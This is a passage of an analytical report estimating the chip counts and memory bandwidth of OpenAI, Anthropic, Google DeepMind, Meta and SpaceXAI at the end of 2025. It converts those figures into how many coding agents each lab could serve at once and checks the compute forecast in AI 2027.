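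The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's own power figures of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), these most likely refer to IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment without cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that they cover the whole facility instead. In that case, OpenAI would have had just over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly few.

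To estimate the number of chips from power capacity, Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, delayed by half a quarter to two quarters for installation. A chip in a data centre needs much more power than its own rating because the server around it also draws power. Epoch AI uses 1,275 watts of server power per H100 or H200 and 1,833 per GB200, then adds about 14% for other equipment, for totals of 1,453 and 2,090 watts.

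The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $16.3 billion in 2025, gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate from spending is 506,000 and the estimate from power is 384,000.

### OpenAI's bandwidth at the end of 2025

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, so estimating memory bandwidth requires the number of each type of chip. Epoch AI's calculation for OpenAI implies about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip. At 1,453 watts per Hopper and 2,090 watts per Blackwell, 1,900 megawatts would run about 663,000 Hoppers and 448,000 Blackwells, or 1.80 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median is 3% lower, partly because the fleet also includes some A100s. The next table scales the chip counts down to match that median.

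| Chips | Number | H100-equivalents | Bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 640,000 | 0.64 million | 2.6 million |
| GB200 and GB300 | 435,000 | 1.10 million | 3.5 million |
| Total | 1.08 million | 1.74 million | 6.1 million |

This assumes that half of the Hoppers are H200s. The total would be 5.6 million terabytes per second if all were H100s and 6.6 million if all were H200s. At the central ratio of 3.5 terabytes per second per H100-equivalent, Epoch AI's interval converts to 4.4 to 7.7 million terabytes per second.

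The true interval may be a little narrower than that. A megawatt of GB200s provides 1.8 times as much arithmetic as a megawatt of Hoppers but only about 1.4 times as much bandwidth. If the calculation starts from power, a wrong guess about the mix of chips therefore causes a smaller error in the bandwidth estimate than in the number of H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's memory bandwidth of 6.1 million terabytes per second is 8.7% of the 70 million that Epoch AI estimates for all chips shipped since 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports the same share for arithmetic capacity, with OpenAI having 8.7% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

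The match shows that the conversion is consistent, but it is weak evidence that the total is right, because Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's sales were used for both sides of the comparison. OpenAI's figure also covers only chips in operation. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, and OpenAI had 11% of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running, and OpenAI had close to 15%.

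Nvidia's annual report provides a somewhat more independent check. In it, Nvidia says that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a meaningful amount of revenue through its cloud providers. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents would be about 13% of the total Nvidia had sold by then. Companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for naming large customers, but Nvidia doesn't say whether OpenAI passed it.

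None of these figures seems to include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the figures by as much as a quarter.

### Anthropic's Trainium and TPU chips

Anthropic has not disclosed its power capacity, so Epoch AI relies on a leaked OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI uses a wider uncertainty range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

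Epoch AI guesses that Amazon's Trainium2 used 52% of Anthropic's power, with a range of 35% to 70%. It groups Nvidia chips and Google TPUs together because they do about the same amount of arithmetic per watt, but their bandwidth differs. The table below splits that group equally between Nvidia chips and TPUs, and uses 2.5 terabytes per second per H100-equivalent for the TPUs, halfway between the figures for the v6e and the v7.

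| Chips | H100-equivalents | Bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2, about 820,000 chips | 540,000 | 2.4 million |
| Nvidia | 323,000 | 1.1 million |
| TPUs | 323,000 | 0.8 million |
| Total | 1.19 million | 4.3 million |

Trainium2 has more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than OpenAI's chips, and TPUs have less. These differences roughly cancel out, so Anthropic's average of 3.6 terabytes per second per H100-equivalent is close to OpenAI's 3.5. The split between Nvidia chips and TPUs is pure assumption. If the second half of the fleet were entirely TPU v6e, the total would be 3.5 million terabytes per second, and if it were entirely Nvidia, 4.6 million. Epoch AI's interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million H100-equivalents gives a wider range, from 3.1 to 6.3 million.

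Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers Epoch AI's estimate of H100-equivalents by 15%. The same change would raise the bandwidth estimate by about 8%, because Trainium2 provides less arithmetic per watt than the other chips but slightly more bandwidth.

Epoch AI's figures for Trainium2 are hard to reconcile. Its documentation of chip users puts about 700,000 of these chips at Anthropic's campus in Indiana and probably another 300,000 at a site in Mississippi, while its documentation of chip sales puts 1.3 million at two sites in January 2026. The larger number would draw 1.1 of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts, well outside the assumed range, but the bandwidth total would rise only to about 4.5 million.

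The disagreement matters more for the world total. Amazon said it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, while Epoch AI's sales estimate for the end of 2025 is 2.5 million. Using Amazon's figure would lower the world total from 70 million terabytes per second to about 67 million.

### Checking Anthropic against its spending

Epoch AI uses reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or 42% as much as OpenAI, whereas the memo puts Anthropic's power at 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations for this apparent discrepancy, including cheaper chips and growth concentrated late in the year.

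Anthropic's stock market prospectus has since provided better numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists computing and infrastructure spending of $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of $7.3 billion for all of 2025. That leaves about $5 billion for the second half of 2025, more than twice the amount for the first half.

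If spending grew smoothly between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, it was running at about $13.3 billion a year at the turn of the year. The documentation cites a SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025 that puts long-term rental prices at $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent-hour. At those prices, Anthropic could rent

$$\frac{13.3 \text{ billion}}{8{,}760 \times 1.30} \approx 1.17 \text{ million}$$

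The high price implies 0.95 million H100-equivalents. The low price implies a figure close to Epoch AI's median of 1.19 million, and both results are inside Epoch AI's interval. Growth late in the year therefore explains most of the apparent contradiction.

### The other laboratories

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are harder to estimate because their parent companies use AI chips for many other things. Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned at the end of 2025, assumes that 69% were running, and multiplies by DeepMind's share:

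$$0.50 \times 0.35 + 0.50 \times 0.57 = 0.46$$

The two 0.50s come from a statement by Google's finance chief that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity serves the cloud business. The 0.35 is DeepMind's share of the cloud half, mostly Gemini for business customers, and the 0.57 is its share of the internal half. Both shares are guesses with wide ranges.

The estimate for Meta works the same way. About three quarters of its 2.3 million H100-equivalents were running. Roughly half of those went to the AI laboratory, and the rest were used to recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI calls this split "pretty rough".

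SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the easiest laboratory to estimate because most of its chips are in two data centres near Memphis whose chip counts are public. At the end of 2025, the two sites had about 200,000 Hoppers and 140,000 Blackwells.

| Laboratory, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents, millions | TB/s per H100-equivalent | Bandwidth, million TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 3.5 | 6.1 (4.4–7.7) |
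| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 2.8 | 4.4 (2.8–7.0) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 3.6 | 4.3 (3.1–6.3) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 3.6 | 3.6 (2.2–5.9) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | 3.5 | 2.2 (2.1–2.8) |

The H100-equivalent figures are from Epoch AI, and the last two columns follow from the chip mixes. For DeepMind, the ratio is based on the assumption that it has TPUs and Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Google's whole fleet, about three to one by arithmetic capacity. AMD chips provide about a fifth of Meta's arithmetic capacity. The ranges in the last column reflect only Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI, 615,000 H100-equivalents.

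DeepMind and OpenAI have nearly equal arithmetic capacity, but DeepMind probably has less memory bandwidth because TPUs have less bandwidth per operation. The intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be the reverse. Together the five laboratories had about 21 million terabytes per second, or 29% of the bandwidth shipped and perhaps 37% of the bandwidth running.

These figures are now a year old. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. GB300s provide about 3.6 million terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per gigawatt. If OpenAI added only GB300s this year, it would end the year with a total of 17 to 21 million terabytes per second.

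Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Rental prices have risen by about 30% this year, so the price per H100-equivalent-hour is probably between $1.30, for old contracts, and $2.10. At those prices, the spending would pay for 2.2 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, with a total memory bandwidth of roughly 8 to 13 million terabytes per second. The bandwidth estimate assumes that the chip mix hasn't changed much, though it probably has, since Anthropic now also rents the older of SpaceXAI's two data centres.

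### The share used for serving

A laboratory can't use all of this bandwidth to serve customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving and research in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments.

Tom's Hardware calculated from Anthropic's prospectus that serving paying customers accounted for at most 44% of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Free use of Claude accounted for at most another 7% in 2026, leaving at least 66% for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

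These are shares of cost, and the shares of bandwidth may differ. Anthropic says it treats its computing as one pool for all workloads, and the prospectus doesn't specify which chips run which workloads. It would make sense to serve long contexts on the chips with the most memory and train on the others.

Research also involves a lot of decoding, because staff use coding agents and reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) guessed that the leading laboratory would use 30% of its computing in 2025 to serve outside customers, 20% to generate training data and 3% to run AI assistants for its own researchers. An estimate of how many tokens a laboratory can generate for any purpose should therefore use a larger share of its computing than an estimate of how many customers it can serve.

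### From bandwidth to simultaneous agents

Suppose OpenAI had used about 3 million terabytes per second, half of its memory bandwidth at the end of 2025, to serve coding agents at 35 tokens per second each. That equals the bandwidth of 5,300 GB200 racks, and OpenAI's Blackwell chips would have filled about 6,000 such racks.

This estimate again has to use Kimi K2.6 in place of OpenAI's own models. With the bandwidth efficiency and fixed delay that Epoch AI fitted to benchmark runs, each rack can run about 800 requests with 128,000 tokens of context, as calculated earlier, or about 4,100 with 25,000 tokens.

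All the racks together could then run 4.2 million requests at the longer context, producing about 150 million tokens per second, or 22 million requests at the shorter one, producing about 750 million. The next table repeats the estimate for other cache designs and for a laboratory that keeps three quarters of its bandwidth for research. Every row uses Kimi K2.6's weights.

| Running requests, millions | 25,000 tokens, half for serving | 128,000 tokens, half | 25,000 tokens, a quarter | 128,000 tokens, a quarter |
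|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache like Llama-3-70B's | 2.3 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| Cache like Kimi K2.6's | 22 | 4.2 | 11 | 2.1 |
| Cache like GLM-5.2's, with sparse attention | 57 | 11 | 29 | 5.6 |

The results range from 230,000 to 57 million for the same fleet of chips. Memory capacity sets the limit in the last row, so more bandwidth would not raise that result.

There are more agents than running requests, because agents regularly stop to wait for tools. For the median AgentX request, an agent writes 444 tokens in about 13 seconds and then pauses for about 4 seconds. One running request therefore corresponds to roughly 1.3 agents, if there is room to keep the waiting agents' contexts.

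These estimates also assume that most of each context is already cached. Without any reuse, prefill would cut the result for 128,000 tokens to about a third.

### A check against measured agents

Artificial Analysis' AgentPerf benchmark lets us skip most of these steps. Its lowest-speed result is 57.5 agents per GB300. At that rate, the roughly 380,000 chips in 5,300 racks would serve 22 million agents.

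This matches the 22 million requests for Kimi K2.6 at 25,000 tokens mostly by luck. The benchmark used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has a far smaller cache, so bandwidth should allow many more agents than the benchmark found. Something else must have limited the test. The required speeds also differ, and most of OpenAI's Blackwell chips at the time were probably the slightly weaker GB200. Still, the measured result makes tens of millions of agents plausible for a model with a very small cache.

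The benchmark also shows that adding up bandwidth across chip generations can mislead. OpenAI's 640,000 Hoppers have 43% of its bandwidth, but at the measured rate of 1.4 agents per H200, they would serve about 0.9 million agents, less than 4% of the total. Its Blackwells would serve 25 million. The H200 was less tuned for the benchmark, but the Hoppers would still contribute only about 16% under Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which counts a GB300 as eight H200s. A laboratory with a choice would use Hoppers for training or for smaller models.

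Multiplying a laboratory's power by the benchmark's agents per megawatt gives far too high an estimate. At the GB300 rack's 61,400 agents per megawatt, 1.9 gigawatts would serve 117 million agents, whereas the chip-by-chip count gives about 26 million, even if no capacity goes to research. The estimate is too high because the benchmark counts only about 940 watts per GB300, when a data centre needs around 2,200, and because much of OpenAI's power went to Hoppers.

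Serving capacity also depends on how the chips are arranged. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) lists 21,053 agents per megawatt for an ordinary server with B300 chips, about a third of the rack's figure, although the chips in both have the same memory bandwidth.

### Which inputs move the answer most

The central estimate of 4.2 million requests, for OpenAI at 128,000 tokens, responds to changes in each input as follows:

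| Input | Range | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per user | 20 to 100 tokens/s | 20 |
| Cache per token | A third to three times Kimi K2.6's | 9 |
| Context length | 25,000 to 128,000 tokens | 5 |
| Bandwidth efficiency | 20% to 60% | 3.5 |
| H100-equivalents | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.8 |
| Share used for serving | 40% to 60% | 1.5 |
| H200s among the Hoppers | None to all | 1.2 |

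Speed and context length define the service, so they are not really sources of error. An analyst can choose them, or measure the speed of the actual product. The size of the cache is the largest real unknown. The number of chips takes the most research to estimate but adds much less uncertainty.

If the remaining errors are independent and each range is treated as a 90% interval, their ratios $q_i$ combine as

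$$\ln q = \sqrt{\sum_i (\ln q_i)^2}$$

For a model known to have Kimi K2.6's dimensions, this gives a range of about 2 to 9 million requests. If the cache could be three times smaller or larger, the range widens to about 1 to 16 million. Both ranges are only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate them, and the guess for bandwidth efficiency is based on benchmark runs with much shorter contexts.

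### The AI 2027 calculation

Dean made a similar estimate in April 2025 to work out how many copies of an AI researcher a leading laboratory could run in 2027. The forecast mostly uses H100-equivalents but uses memory bandwidth for this question. Its bandwidth unit is 3.6 terabytes per second, which is between the bandwidths of two versions of the H100. OpenAI's 6.1 million terabytes per second would be 1.7 million such units, almost the same as its number of H100-equivalents.

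The calculation uses an imagined chip, designed by the laboratory itself, with 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 17.8 terabytes of memory:

1. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. Dean sets aside another 1.8 for other purposes, which leaves 11 for caches.
2. With an average context of 20,000 tokens, this is enough for 440 copies per chip, at 25 gigabytes each.
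3. Each step reads the weights and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total, so every copy produces 45 tokens per second.
4. A thousand chips run 440,000 copies at that speed.

For higher speeds, Dean spreads each set of weights over ten chips and runs only ten copies with that set. A thousand chips then run 1,000 copies, but at 1,350 tokens per second. The forecast for early 2027 lies in between, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips, which would be 6% of the laboratory's computing.

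The method is sound, and step 3 is the same rule that gives 43 tokens per second for a GB200 rack with full memory. The inputs are more doubtful. Dean assumes that the chips reach their full bandwidth. At 30% of that bandwidth, reading the caches alone would limit 300,000 copies to about 115 tokens per second each, half the forecast speed. The assumed context of 20,000 tokens also looks short, since the median coding-agent call has 119,000. At 128,000 tokens, 69 copies would fit on a chip instead of 440.

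The size of the cache could outweigh both. The 25 gigabytes work out to 1.25 megabytes per token. That is a tenth of what full keys and values at 4 bits would need with the dimensions Dean lists, a reduction the forecast doesn't explain, but it is still 36 times what Kimi K2.6 stores per token. A model with 10 trillion weights might well need a larger cache than Kimi, though recent designs suggest that much less than a megabyte per token could be enough.

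Dean also expected the special chip to have 7.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per H100-equivalent, about twice the average of OpenAI's fleet in 2025. Nvidia's Rubin, the main new chip for 2027, has 2.5 terabytes per second per H100-equivalent. Without such a special chip, the same 6% of a laboratory's arithmetic would come with roughly a third of the bandwidth.

The hardware forecast has been more accurate, partly because two errors cancelled out. Dean predicted 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI now estimates 20 million sold and 12 to 16 million running. Dean started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024 and expected the stock to double, but Epoch AI finds that it tripled in 2025, which implies a starting point of less than 7 million.
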